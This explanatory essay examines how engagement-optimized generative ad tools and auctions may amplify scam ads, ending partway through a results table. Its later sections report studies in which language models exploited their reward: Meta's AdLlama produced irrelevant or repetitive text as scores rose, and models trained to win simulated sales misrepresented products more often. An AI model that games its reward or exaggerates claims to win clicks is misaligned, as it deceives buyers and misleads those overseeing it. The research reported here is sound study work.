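# How engagement-optimized ad generation can amplify fraud

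## How online ads are written, chosen and shown

Online advertising platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, Google and TikTok sell impressions, each of which is one showing of an ad to one user. Software settles each sale just before the ad appears. For a long time people wrote the ads and software only placed them. Since 2023 the largest platforms have also offered generative ad tools, which use AI to write or draw ad variants, versions of an ad that differ in text, image, video or layout. The platform shows several variants, records how users respond, and spends more of the advertiser's budget on those that draw the most clicks or sales.

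A scam ad, meaning a paid ad that tries to obtain money or data by deception, goes through the same process as other ads. Much of that process relies on records of clicks and purchases, and a deceived buyer leaves the same records as a satisfied one, at least at first. This raises the suspicion that writing and testing ads automatically helps fraud. Whether it does may depend on the step, so it is useful to consider each step separately. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has the best-documented version of these steps.

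### From account to approved ad

A shop that wants to advertise televisions, for example, first opens an advertiser account. The platform may then check the legal identity of whoever is paying, which is called advertiser verification. Next, the shop chooses a business objective, such as website visits or purchases, picks an audience and uploads the ad, as Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes. Choosing the audience is called targeting. The audience can be as broad as all adults in a country or as narrow as people who have already visited the shop's website.

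The shop also sets a bid, or sets a cap and lets the platform bid for it. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), a study of Facebook's system, lists five parts of an ad that the advertiser controls: the text, the image or video, and the domain, title and description that appear with them. At that time, Facebook automatically copied the domain, title and description from the code of the destination page, so whoever ran the page controlled them.

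If the shop switches on text generation, Meta's software writes alternative versions of the shop's ad text, drawing on the original wording, the shop's earlier ads and its business Page. Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API* gives a sample in which one line, evidently the seller's own, is "Buy some cool LED TV at cheap price". The others include the phrases "an unbeatable price", "best LED TV deals" and "high-quality options". This is ordinary sales talk, not fraud, but the seller's line doesn't mention quality, and the software had no evident way to determine it. Meta gives no warranty that the suggestions are accurate and makes the advertiser responsible for previewing them.

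*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ads Manager, Meta's ordinary advertising interface, suggests versions of an advertiser's text. The advertiser can accept, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run at most five versions of a text. The researchers, who work at Meta, also trained a version of the underlying model on past click-through rates (clicks divided by impressions) so that it writes the kind of text people have tended to click.

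The shop then submits the ad, and the platform reviews it before it runs. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) notes that platforms often set their own rules for ads and enforce them with a mixture of automatic and manual checks. At this stage, the human or automated reviewer has the ad, the account's history and the landing page (the page that opens after a click), but no complaints about the ad, because nobody has responded to it yet.

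### The auction

Each time a user scrolls toward a free slot, the platform gathers the ads that have passed review and whose targeting includes that user, then holds an auction among them. There are far too many candidates to score each one carefully, so a retrieval stage first narrows them down. Meta built its current retrieval system, Andromeda, partly to handle the "exponential" growth in ad variants from its own generative tools (Meta, 2024).

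The survivors go through further ranking and then compete on a single score. Meta multiplies the advertiser's bid by an estimated action rate and adds a quality score, which *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) writes out as a formula:

**Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The ad with the highest total value gets the impression. The bid is what the advertiser is willing to pay for the action it wants, which may be a click or a conversion such as a purchase, sign-up or message. The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the person seeing the ad is to take that action. Multiplying the two gives the impression's monetary value to the advertiser. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) expresses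 total value more briefly, as the advertiser's bid for the impression plus a "quality bid".

In an invented example, the television shop offers $20 per sale and the model estimates a 1% chance that this user will buy, so the first part of the shop's score is 20 cents. A rival offers $10, but the model estimates a 3% chance of a sale, which makes 30 cents. If their quality scores are equal, the rival wins with half the bid. An advertiser can therefore raise its score by bidding more or by running an ad that gets more people to act.

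The quality score is the part of the formula that could count against a scam. According to Meta and to Instagram's help pages, it draws on feedback from people who view, hide or report the ad, and on signs of low quality such as too much text in the image, sensationalized language or engagement bait. Instagram adds that clickbait does not improve an ad's performance. These lists may be incomplete, but every item on them concerns how the ad is presented or how viewers react to it, and none tests whether the television exists. A calm, well-made scam ad that few people report could therefore score well. Outsiders cannot easily judge how often the quality score outweighs the rest of the formula, because Meta's models control all three values and advertisers cannot see them.

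Meta adjusts the scores for other reasons too. Pacing multipliers speed up or slow down an ad so that its budget lasts the intended time. After a June 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta also developed a multiplier that changes the bids of housing ads so that the people who see each ad resemble its eligible audience in gender and estimated race. Timmaraju and colleagues report that Meta has applied it to housing ads for all US users. Meta can therefore adjust the auction for purposes other than increasing revenue or user response.

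Google names similar ingredients. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* lists bids, campaign goals and a quality score.

### Generation, selection and delivery

The term "the algorithm" lumps together three things that software does here: it generates variants of an ad, selects among them by results, and delivers ads to particular people. For example, a generative tool writes a line about an unbeatable price, and if that line draws more clicks than the others, the platform shows it more often. The platform also chooses which eligible users see the ad at all, favoring those its model predicts will respond. Selection by results is older than generative AI. Before Meta's text tool existed, advertisers used a feature called Multiple Text Optimization to test several human-written texts against each other.

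Selection and delivery are hard to separate in practice, because the system estimates the action rate for each pairing of an ad with a person. Meta's background generator creates several backgrounds for a product picture and delivers the one the audience is most likely to respond to. Meta's *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative* describes another feature, which chooses a catalog item's description based on what each viewer is likely to engage with. Each kind of user may therefore have a different winning version, with no overall winner. This complicates research, because one version may get more clicks either because its text is better or because the system showed it to people who click more readily. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) is an attempt to address this problem.

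The difference between targeting and delivery also matters for deciding who is responsible when a bad ad reaches a vulnerable person. Ali and colleagues collected the Facebook ads that 132 paid participants saw over three months and classified more than 32,000 of them. Of the ads they called problematic, 22 percent had no specific targeting, and untargeted ads still reached some demographic groups more than others. They infer that Facebook's delivery played a significant role in these differences. Their category is wider than fraud, however, and includes clickbait and ads for sensitive things such as gambling or alcohol as well as deceptive ads.

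### After the click

A click takes the user to the landing page, which usually belongs to the advertiser. If the user buys the television there, the sale counts as a conversion and is reported to the platform. Instagram says its models predict action rates and quality better as more people view an ad, give feedback on it or click through to buy. Because sales are rare compared with clicks and provide a noisy signal, Jiang and colleagues trained their ad-writing model on clicks, even though they regard conversions as the true goal.

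The loop works the same way for a fake shop. The platform records the payment as a conversion within minutes, and its system learns to look for more people like the buyer. The platform finds out weeks later that no parcel came, if the buyer complains to it at all.

These predictions are still improving. Meta (2026) reports that a new ranking model, in use on Instagram since the last quarter of 2025, raised conversions by 3 percent and click-through rates by 5 percent among the users it covered.

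### What the generative tools do in late 2026

Advantage+ is Meta's set of automated features for audience, placement, budget and the ad itself. Meta's tools can write text, generate backgrounds, extend a picture beyond its edges, add overlays and stickers, and translate an English voiceover into Spanish in a voice similar to the original speaker's. Meta puts an "AI info" label on images that its tools created or materially edited, though in some cases the label appears only inside the ad's menu. The label does not indicate whether the offer is genuine.

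Google's nearest equivalent is Performance Max, which gives advertisers access to Google's ad space through a single campaign. Its text customization feature writes headlines and descriptions from the advertiser's landing page. According to Google's *About text customization in Performance Max campaigns*, these run only when Google predicts that they will do better than the advertiser's own, and Google reviews and refreshes them at least every 48 hours. Google presents the use of the landing page as a way to keep ads accurate. That is reasonable when the page is honest, but if the page belongs to a fake shop, the generated ad would repeat its false claims.

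Asset Studio, a workspace inside Google Ads, began as a beta in August 2025 with image generation and basic video, according to PPC Land's *Asset Studio gets Gemini Omni and 1-Click Creative Testing at GML 2026* (2026). Google's *Asset Studio is entering a new era of AI-powered creativity* (2026) announced a new version in May. The advertiser supplies a brief, brand guidelines and a website, receives a range of ads on several themes, and can click once to start a test of which ad performs best. EcomCrew's *Google Now Lets Any Advertiser Generate Ad Videos With AI* (2026) reports that on August 27 Google opened video generation from a text prompt to every advertiser using Demand Gen, another Google Ads campaign type. Google's *New reporting and genAI tools to boost creative results* says that the company fine-tuned the image generator in Google Ads on advertising performance data, so past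 results shape the output before any new test begins.

Default settings matter because a scammer who never changes them still gets the features they turn on. Google turns on text customization by default in Performance Max. In search campaigns, it comes on with AI Max, a newer group of settings, according to Google's *About text customization in Search campaigns*. Google planned to start automatically moving campaigns with text customization to AI Max in September 2026, according to Fernandez (2026) in *Google clarifies how AI writes Performance Max text customization copy*.

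Meta's defaults vary by feature. Automated audience and placement are generally on by default, according to The Keyword's *Meta integrates Advantage+ into default ad campaigns*. For advertisers who connect through Meta's programming interface, nearly every creative feature is off until they opt in, and an ad with AI-generated features must start paused so that the advertiser can preview it, according to Meta's February 2026 instructions. One exception is video from product catalogs, which Meta began showing in catalog ads in autumn 2025 unless the advertiser opted out, according to its *Marketing API Upcoming Change to Dynamic Media Default Opt-In* (2025).

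Marketing Brew's *How Meta's AI push is changing ad creation* (2026) reports that Hayley Owen of the agency Deutsch compared searching for newly activated Meta ad features to Whac-A-Mole. Meta spokesperson Alisha Swinteck responded that since March 2026 the company has saved an advertiser's opt-out from Advantage+ creative for later campaigns, and that opting out brings no penalty. Shopifreaks' *Meta Advantage+ is forcing unwanted AI creative on brands* (2026) recounts an earlier case from Business Insider, in which Meta replaced a top-performing ad for the clothing brand True Classic. The original showed a young man in a fleece set, and the replacement was an AI-generated picture of a grandmother in an armchair. The replacement ran for several days before customers alerted the brand.

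TikTok's Symphony tools generate video ads. Its Smart+, according to The Keyword, uses large AI models for targeting and delivery, much like Performance Max.

Use of these tools is uneven. Jiang and colleagues' test in early 2024 included nearly 35,000 US advertisers and 640,000 variants, so Meta's text tool had reached a large population within months of its release. The agency Hawke Media told Marketing Brew that Advantage+ campaigns make up 60 to 70 percent of its spending on Meta, mostly for placement and budget. Big brands are warier of generated content. Owen had yet to find a client willing to hand over the creative work, and other clients worry about legal risk. Yet Andromeda favors advertisers who upload many varied ads, and one client's request grew into a job of 1,000 pieces. Fraudsters have the same incentive to produce varied ads, and they have no brand to protect.

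### Kinds of scam ad, and where to stop them

Most scam ads fall into a few kinds, and the best place to catch them differs from one to the next.

| Kind | Usual form | Where a platform can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Fake investment | Promises high, safe returns and leads to a trading site or chat group that takes deposits | Account creation, by checking identity and any financial license; ad review, by checking the promised returns |
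| Fake shop | Sells discounted goods that never arrive or turn out worthless | Checks on the seller and the landing page; complaints after the sale |
| Impersonation | Falsely claims to come from, or have the endorsement of, a real person, brand or institution | Ad review, by comparing faces, names and logos with the identity behind the account |
| False health or benefit offer | Advertises a miracle cure, or a government payment in exchange for personal details | Ad review of the claim; checks on what the landing page asks for |

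Some fraudulent ads fit more than one category. A faked video of a politician recommending a trading site is both an impersonation ad and a fake investment ad, so the platform has two chances to catch it. Fake shops are harder to catch because their ads may use the same words as an honest discounter's, and the evidence of fraud appears only after people have paid.

A generative tool can also help stop fraud by declining to write an ad variant that promises guaranteed profits. When an ad looks suspicious but is not provably false, the platform can take the milder step of lowering its auction score so that it wins fewer impressions.

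People outside the company can also look for scams in an ad library, a public, searchable archive of the ads a platform runs. Meta's library includes all active ads and is open to everyone, including people without a Facebook account. A bank can search there for ads that misuse its name, even if the targeting excludes all its employees. The library doesn't show which ads a given person saw, so Ali and colleagues had to install a browser extension on their participants' computers to record them.

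## Why optimizing for clicks can favor deceptive ads

The argument that automated ad writing and testing helps fraud concerns what the platform measures, how it picks among ad variants, how it sells impressions, and how it learns about each user. The argument doesn't require anyone at the platform to want fraud, but it relies on assumptions at every step, and some of them are doubtful. Figures in the worked examples are invented unless a source is given.

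### What a click measures

People click on an ad before they see the goods, so clicks measure how attractive the offer looks. A fake shop can advertise a television for $40 because it doesn't have to deliver one, while an honest shop can't go below a price it can afford to honor. Optimizing for clicks can therefore favor the fake shop's ad.

A platform can't observe whether an ad left the buyer better off, so it uses clicks as a proxy, and advertisers compete to produce them. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models a version of this problem as a game between people who make online content. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as clickbait headlines. Both raise engagement, but users like quality and dislike tricks, and gaining a little more engagement takes less effort with tricks. The platform recommends the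 content with the highest engagement. At equilibrium, where no creator can gain by changing strategy, users can end up worse off than if the platform had picked at random from the content they were willing to consume.

The model also limits how far tricks alone can go. Users can tell in advance whether a piece is worth their time and skip it if it isn't, so a creator who adds tricks has to add quality to keep them. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality and tricks tend to rise together, and they found the same correlation in Twitter data. They acknowledge that real users can't always judge content beforehand. A scam victim finds out only after paying, so the fraudster needs no quality at all. The model therefore probably understates the problem for fraud, although this is an extrapolation and not something the paper proves.

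Counting conversions instead of clicks helps somewhat, because an ad that attracts only idle curiosity then gets no credit. But customers still pay before they receive what they bought. In *Price Salience and Product Choice*, Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analyzed an experiment on the ticket site StubHub involving several million people. Users who did not see the fees upfront spent about 21 percent more and were 14 percent more likely to complete a purchase. Hidden fees are far from fraud, but a system that tested both designs and kept the one with more purchases would have chosen to hide the fees.

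### Picking the best of many variants

Suppose a generative tool writes n variants, each with an independent 5% chance of being deceptive, and suppose that any deceptive variant outperforms any honest one. The platform runs them all and keeps the best. The winner is honest only if every variant is honest, so:

**Probability that the winner is deceptive = 1 − 0.95ⁿ**

The last column of the table adds a review that removes 80% of the deceptive variants and none of the honest ones before the test.

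| Variants tested | Deceptive winner, no review | Deceptive winner, after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 65% |

These figures are upper bounds for the given share of deceptive variants, mainly because deceptive ads don't always win. Many lies are dull or implausible. If deception had no effect on clicks, the figure in the middle column would stay at 5% however many variants ran, and if it put people off, the figure would fall below 5%.

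The variants are unlikely to be independent either. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that when a language model wrote titles for goods on a large Alibaba shopping platform, sets of ten titles per item were more repetitive than sets of five. If ten variants reword the same honest claim, the tool has had fewer than ten independent chances to produce a false one.

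Then there is noise. The usual formula for the number of impressions each variant needs is:

**Impressions per variant = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true click-through rates (CTRs). The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists (the significance level), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). Telling a CTR of 1.0% from one of 1.5% takes about 7,700 impressions per variant, so a test of 100 variants needs about 770,000, before any correction for multiple comparisons. Telling 1.0% from 1.1% takes about 163,000 per variant. A test will therefore usually miss small advantages, but it will fairly soon identify an ad whose false claim raises clicks by half.

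Many ads never get that much traffic. Chen and colleagues tested titles for a million items over two weeks, showing users the generated titles and the human-written one with equal probability, and only a small fraction of items passed 500 views. When the model wrote more titles per item, at least one of them beat the human title more often, even though each generated title's chance of winning fell. Some of those wins may have been luck. If ten generated titles and the human one were equally good, a generated title would still come first ten times in eleven, ignoring ties. When the winner is chosen almost at random, the chance that it is deceptive moves back toward 5%.

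A platform can shift the budget before results are statistically significant, and it can draw on data from similar ads. Its comparisons may also mislead the advertiser by mixing the effect of an ad's content with the effect of who the platform showed it to, as Braun and Schwartz (2024) argue in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* replies that advertisers on Meta can reduce this distortion enough to make meaningful comparisons. The dispute matters less for fraud than for marketing research, because a scam ad that wins through delivery has still reached gullible people.

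The 5% calculation best fits a mostly honest advertiser, such as a real television shop whose tool occasionally invents a discount. The deceptive share of its ads can rise over time. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that in simulated markets, models trained to win sales can come to misrepresent products more often. In a fake shop's campaign, every variant is already deceptive, and testing finds the most effective one. If the variants' true click-through rates follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.0% and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the best of 10 averages about 1.3% and the best of 100 about 1.5%. Honest sellers gain just as much from the same test, so testing alone doesn't favor fraud. Fraudsters have an advantage because they can test a wider range of claims, including false ones.

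### How a deceptive ad wins the auction

Suppose an honest shop and a scammer each bid $10 per conversion. The platform predicts that 1% of the shop's impressions and 1.5% of the scammer's will lead to a conversion. If their quality scores are equal, the shop's auction score is $0.10 per impression and the scammer's is $0.15, so the scammer wins. If the winner pays the runner-up's auction score, the scammer pays $0.10 per impression. It needs about 67 impressions per conversion, so each conversion costs it $6.67. At the same price per impression, the shop would have paid $10 per conversion.

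The price of 10 cents per impression doesn't depend on the scammer's own conversion rate. If a more convincing lie raised that rate to 3%, the price would stay the same and the cost per conversion would fall to $3.33. An advertiser in such an auction pays nothing extra when people who respond to the ad are harmed.

Under another payment rule the discount might shrink or vanish, but the ranking would still favor the higher predicted rate. The quality score could reverse the ranking if the shop's score exceeded the scammer's by more than 5 cents, which is half of what the shop's bid contributes. Quality scores can improve rankings when clicks do not correspond to value, for instance when the ad text might confuse users, according to slides on search advertising posted by the American Antitrust Institute (2018). The platform has to recognize that confusion before it can adjust the score.

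Assuming equal bids also understates the fake shop's advantage. If the honest shop makes $10 on a $200 television, it can't profitably bid more than $10 for a sale. A fake shop keeps nearly all of the $200. If it bid $50, it would score 75 cents at a conversion rate of 1.5%, and 50 cents even if its ad were no more persuasive than the honest one. A fake shop can therefore win impressions by bidding more, even without optimized text.

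*Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying fault in general terms. In a textbook auction, the bidder with the highest private value wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is the best outcome for the bidders as a group. The paper defines the welfare from a sale as the winner's private value plus the effect on everyone else. Bids don't reflect that effect, so the harm can be arbitrarily large. Medical scams are among the paper's examples. Suppose the scammer in the example above steals card details and sells them for $10 per victim, and each victim loses $100. An impression is worth 15 cents to the scammer and costs users $1.50 on average, a net loss of $1.35, whereas the honest shop's ad would have added 10 cents. The model is simpler than a real ad auction, with identical items for sale and no quality adjustment, so it shows that such harm can happen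 but not how often.

### The feedback loop

The response rate is predicted for each combination of ad and person, so one response changes what that person sees next. Suppose 10% of users are susceptible to one kind of scam and respond to 5% of the ads for it, while everyone else responds to 0.5%. For a user with no history, the predicted rate is 0.95%. A scammer who bids $10 therefore gets a score of 9.5 cents and loses to an honest shop with a score of 10 cents.

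Suppose the user sees the scam ad when no honest rival is bidding, and responds. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this user is susceptible rises from 10% to 53%. The predicted rate triples to 2.9% and the scammer's score rises to 29 cents, so the scammer now beats the shop. The user would have to ignore 48 similar ads in a row before the shop won again, because responses are rare and a single one changes the estimate a lot, while each ignored ad barely changes it.

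Real prediction models are far more complicated than this two-type example, but they also learn from responses. Consumer Reports (2026), summarizing a Reuters investigation of Meta's internal documents, describes a feedback loop in which people who clicked on scam ads were then shown more of them. This evidence is secondhand and covers only one company.

The loop works only if the system treats the next scam as similar to the last one and the user remains as likely to respond. Someone who has lost $200 to a fake shop may well become more careful, and the predictions would eventually reflect that. But victims become more careful only once they realize that no parcel is coming, and the loop can run until then.

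### What works against deception

An honest business has good reasons to avoid deceptive ads, even profitable ones. Say the television shop earns $10 on a first sale and a satisfied customer later brings in another $20. An accurate ad that converts 1% of impressions is worth 30 cents per impression. An exaggerated ad converts 1.5%, but the disappointed buyers never return, so it is worth only 15 cents. Refunds would lower that.

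The shop's owner prefers the accurate ad, but a system that counts first purchases favors the exaggerated one and will move the budget toward it unless somebody intervenes. One solution is for the shop to bid what a customer is worth over time. If it bids $30 per sale, its accurate ad scores 30 cents and beats the scammer who bids $10 and scores 15 cents. It would still lose to the fake shop that bids $50.

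*Focus on the Long-Term*, a study of ads on Google search, found that people's general tendency to click on ads changes with experience, depending on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked on earlier. It concluded that attention to user satisfaction makes business sense. The loss of future clicks on all its ads is probably a platform's strongest commercial reason to remove deceptive ones. However, the study measured quality by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the landing page, and a polished fake shop could do well on both.

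Fraudsters with disposable accounts escape most of these pressures. They don't expect repeat customers. Refund demands and bad reviews arrive after they have abandoned the shop's name, and a new account has no record of complaints. Users' loss of trust does hurt them slightly, but all advertisers share that harm, while the fraudsters keep the money from their scams.

Replacing an account can be cheap compared with what it earns. The scammer in the auction example makes $3.33 per victim after paying for ads. If a new account costs $50, the scammer recovers that after 15 victims, or about 1,000 impressions. That is too few impressions to test even one variant properly, but the scammer can copy a promising text into the next account and complete the test over a series of short-lived accounts. If a new account cost $5,000, the scammer would need 1,500 victims and 100,000 impressions per account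 to break even. Measures that raise this cost, or that act before the first payment, are harder to evade than those that depend on reputation.

### Why a platform might leave fraud in place

Removing the scammer would cost the platform money. If the auction example included a third advertiser with a score of 6 cents, the platform would collect 10 cents per impression with the scammer present, but only 6 cents from the honest shop that would win without it. Removal would also reduce revenue in auctions where the scammer comes second and pushes up the price that an honest winner pays.

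In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2024) ask when a platform would accept this loss. In their main model, safe and harmful firms pay a platform the same price for each interaction with a user. Harmful firms gain more from each interaction than safe firms do, but the damage they cause exceeds their gain. The platform can look for harmful firms and block them, but catching a larger share costs more. Users can't refuse the interactions, much like people shown ads on social media, and they value the platform enough to stay despite the harm.

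The result depends on whether victims can recover money from the firms. If they can recover enough, the harmful firms are no longer profitable customers, and the platform deters them by setting a price they won't pay. Firms are "judgment proof" if they have too little money within reach of a court, and fraudsters with disposable accounts are an extreme case. When the harmful firms are judgment proof, a platform with no liability of its own does no screening.

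Suppose a safe firm gains $10 from an interaction and harms nobody, while a harmful firm gains $15 and has a 50% chance of costing the user $100. Society loses $35, on average, from each interaction with the harmful firm. The platform charges $10 per interaction, the most a safe firm will pay. With no liability, it earns $10 from every harmful interaction and has no reason to look for the firms responsible. If it must pay $90 whenever a user is harmed, it expects to lose $35 on each harmful interaction, the same as society's loss, so it screens the right amount. If it must pay the full $100, it expects to lose $40 and screens too much, because it ignores the $5 that the harmful firm keeps. Hua and Spier therefore favor liability for somewhat less than the full harm in this case.

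In a second version, users can decline to buy, as on a shopping site. If they can see how carefully the platform screens and they take the full risk into account, liability is unnecessary, because their fear of harm lowers what sellers can charge and therefore what the platform earns. Liability can even do damage in that case. If users ignore the harm, the original result holds again. People who respond to scam ads seem closer to this case, though most have presumably heard that scams exist.

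In one extension of the model, screening sometimes blocks safe firms by mistake. The platform then screens less, and the best level of liability is the same or higher. In the main model, the platform can't charge detected harmful firms a higher price. Hua and Spier note that if it could, the extra revenue would give it more reason to keep them. This is a possible objection to penalty bids, which make suspected fraudsters pay more to win an impression.

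*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similarly bleak result without outright fraud. In its model, a platform shows ads that carry some real information about a product. Sophisticated users know how often an ad makes an unsuitable product look good, and naive users underestimate it. In the simplest version of the model, unless the two groups' beliefs are close, the platform makes the most money by showing so many ads that sophisticated users leave, while naive users stay and buy too much. This outcome becomes more likely as the ads become more misleading. Sophisticated users are also worse off, because demand from naive buyers raises the product's price.

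In this model, competition between platforms does not fully solve the problem, because naive users overvalue the ads and don't avoid the platforms that show the most. Learning from bad experiences reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the best policy keeps some advertising, because the ads in their model inform as well as mislead. But scam ads are purely deceptive advertising, for which the researchers say a ban or strict regulation is best.

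Johnen and Somogyi (2024), in *Deceptive Features on Platforms*, find that a platform may have a stronger incentive than its sellers to hide the sellers' extra fees from naive buyers. Hiding fees helps the platform influence how buyers and sellers attract each other, which matters less to an individual seller.

Lefouili and Madio (2022), in *The economics of platform liability*, are more cautious about legal remedies. They identify reasons for platforms to act against misconduct even without liability, and warn that stricter rules also change prices, investment and business models. A single rule for all platforms could strengthen the largest ones. They also discuss an argument that European law at the time discouraged platforms from monitoring, because it did not protect those that looked for illegal content in good faith. The survey covers counterfeits, copyright infringement and unlawful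 content such as hate speech, so its conclusions may not carry over to scam ads, where buyers may receive nothing.

Hua and Spier treat screening as effort spent on each firm, but platforms review individual ads, and generative tools let one firm submit a great many. If review catches 90% of deceptive ads and its mistakes are independent, a fraudster who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. But if one detection closes the whole account, that fraudster will almost certainly lose the account.

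## Experiments with language models trained to win clicks or sales

The examples in the previous section assumed that a generative tool makes 5% of its ad variants deceptive. If false or exaggerated claims draw clicks, a model trained to win clicks may learn to write more of them, which would raise that share before the platform tests any variants.

Two studies from 2025 come closest to testing whether engagement-optimized ad generation amplifies fraud. Jiang and colleagues at Meta trained a model on clicks and tried it with real advertisers, but they did not measure whether its ads were true. El and Zou at Stanford University measured truthfulness, but with simulated customers.

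### Meta's AdLlama

Meta built the first version of its text tool, released in November 2023, by training Llama 2 Chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate rewritten ads. A larger model had produced the rewrites, following instructions such as "make actionable" and "focus selling point". For an improved version, Meta added rewrites by human contractors, but it still did not train the tool on clicks.

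Jiang and colleagues trained the improved version further and called the result AdLlama. Their data came from advertisers who had tested several human-written texts in the same ad. The picture, title and targeting stayed the same, so the researchers attributed any difference in click-through rate (CTR) to the text, although differences in delivery may explain some of it. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions each. From these they built about 7 million preference pairs, each made up of a text with a higher CTR and one with a lower CTR. None of the filters they list checked whether a text was true.

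The pairs served to train a reward model, a model that predicts which text people will respond to and gives each text a score, r. The difference between two scores implies a probability:

**Probability that text 1 gets more clicks than text 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))**

For example, a text that scores 0.28 higher than another should win 57% of the time. The finished reward model also happened to pick the winner in 57% of pairs it was not trained on, compared with 50% for guessing.

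That accuracy looks low partly because the pairs are noisy. Suppose two texts have true CTRs of 3.0% and 3.3%. With 2,000 impressions each, the better text gets more clicks only about 71% of the time, so a perfect judge of ad text would still appear to be wrong in 29% of such pairs. Chen and colleagues had the same problem at Alibaba. Their models picked the winner 52% of the time after training on items with few views, and 58% after training on items with many.

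The last step was reinforcement learning. AdLlama writes texts, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring texts more likely. The training maximizes the average value of this expression:

**r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref) − α × length(y)**

The advertiser's original text is x, and the new text is y. The model in training is π, and π_ref is a fixed reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from π_ref in the texts it tends to produce. The weights β and α set the strength of the two penalties. The researchers added the length penalty because the model had tended to write too much.

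No term in the expression refers to the product. The KL penalty may indirectly discourage some wild claims, since it penalizes text that the reference model would rarely write. But phrases like "an unbeatable price" are common in advertising, so the penalty would do little to discourage them.

The researchers saw the model exploit its reward. After a certain number of training steps, the scores kept rising while the text became irrelevant or repetitive, so they used a second reward model and a small set of human judgments to choose an earlier version of the model. A plausible false claim about a television is much harder for readers to notice than repetitive text, and a human judge who sees only the ad text might well prefer an ad that contains one.

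### What the trial measured

The trial ran for ten weeks, from February 16 to April 25, 2024, and covered 34,849 US advertisers. Jiang and colleagues randomly gave about half of them AdLlama and the rest the improved imitation model. AdLlama raised CTR by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 13%. Without adjusting for the advertisers' past results, CTR was 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% with the imitation model, a difference of 13%. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that AdLlama raised CTR, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

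Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variants, about 19.9 each compared with 16.8, although they created no more ads. The researchers read this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. But the extra variants could also have contributed to the main result, because the best of a larger set tends to do better even if the average text has not improved. The trial doesn't show how much of the 6.7% gain came from the wording and how much from the extra variants.

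A separate analysis found that AdLlama increased clicks per advertiser but didn't clearly change impressions. In theory, an ad with a higher predicted response should win more auctions and reach more people. That effect may have been too small to detect, since the estimate for impressions was imprecise, or fixed budgets may have prevented it. The trial therefore doesn't show that AdLlama helped ads reach more people.

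Neither the paper nor its supplement reports any measure of deception, complaints, refunds or even purchases. The researchers discuss several goals the model leaves out, including creativity, obedience to an advertiser's instructions and variety across the platform, but accuracy is not among them. The supplement says the machine-written examples used to train the imitation models had "higher hallucination rates" than the human-written ones, meaning they contained more invented material, but it gives no such rate for AdLlama. So the extra clicks could have come from clearer writing, exaggeration or both.

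Advertisers had to select a suggestion before it could run. An honest shop would presumably reject a claim it knew to be false, but a fake shop has no reason to reject any claim that might bring in sales.

Presumably AdLlama would help a fake shop get clicks too. If the fake television shop and its honest rival both use it and their predicted response rates rise by the same proportion, the ranking between them is unlikely to change much. The fake shop pulls ahead if the tool helps it more, which might happen because its own writing was worse to begin with or because the tool suggests claims that the honest shop deletes. Such tools could help small businesses that lack marketing expertise, as Jiang and colleagues point out, but they could also help inexperienced fraudsters who lack it.

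### Simulated shoppers and "Moloch's Bargain"

El and Zou asked whether training a model to sell makes it less truthful. They used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two open-weight models about the same size as AdLlama. They took product descriptions from Amazon's electronics section, 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for evaluation. For each product, the models had to write a one-paragraph sales pitch that encouraged people to buy it "while staying true to the provided description".

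For each product, 20 simulated shoppers read two competing pitches, wrote down their thoughts and chose one pitch. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all the shoppers, each with a short biography. Some biographies came from films, including those of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered Shakespearean actor from *Galaxy Quest*. In a second set of experiments, each shopper had only an age, sex, education level, income and place of residence.

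The researchers tried two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the pitch that most shoppers preferred, together with the reasoning it wrote before that pitch, and discards the losing pitch. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 shoppers wrote about the two pitches. The idea is that these comments contain more information than a vote, such as which part of a pitch was convincing.

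After training, each model competed against its untrained version on the products it had not seen. GPT-4o then checked the pitches for misrepresentation. The table gives the results for both audiences. The gain in win rate is in percentage points above the 50% expected from equally good pitches. The counts of flagged pitches were calculated from the published percentages and are averages over three runs of the check.

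| Shoppers | Model | Training method | Gain in win rate | Flagged pitches out of 1,024, untrained → trained | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 points | 23 → 25 | 5.7% |
| Biographies | Llama | Text feedback | 5.9 points | 23 → 27 | 14.0% |
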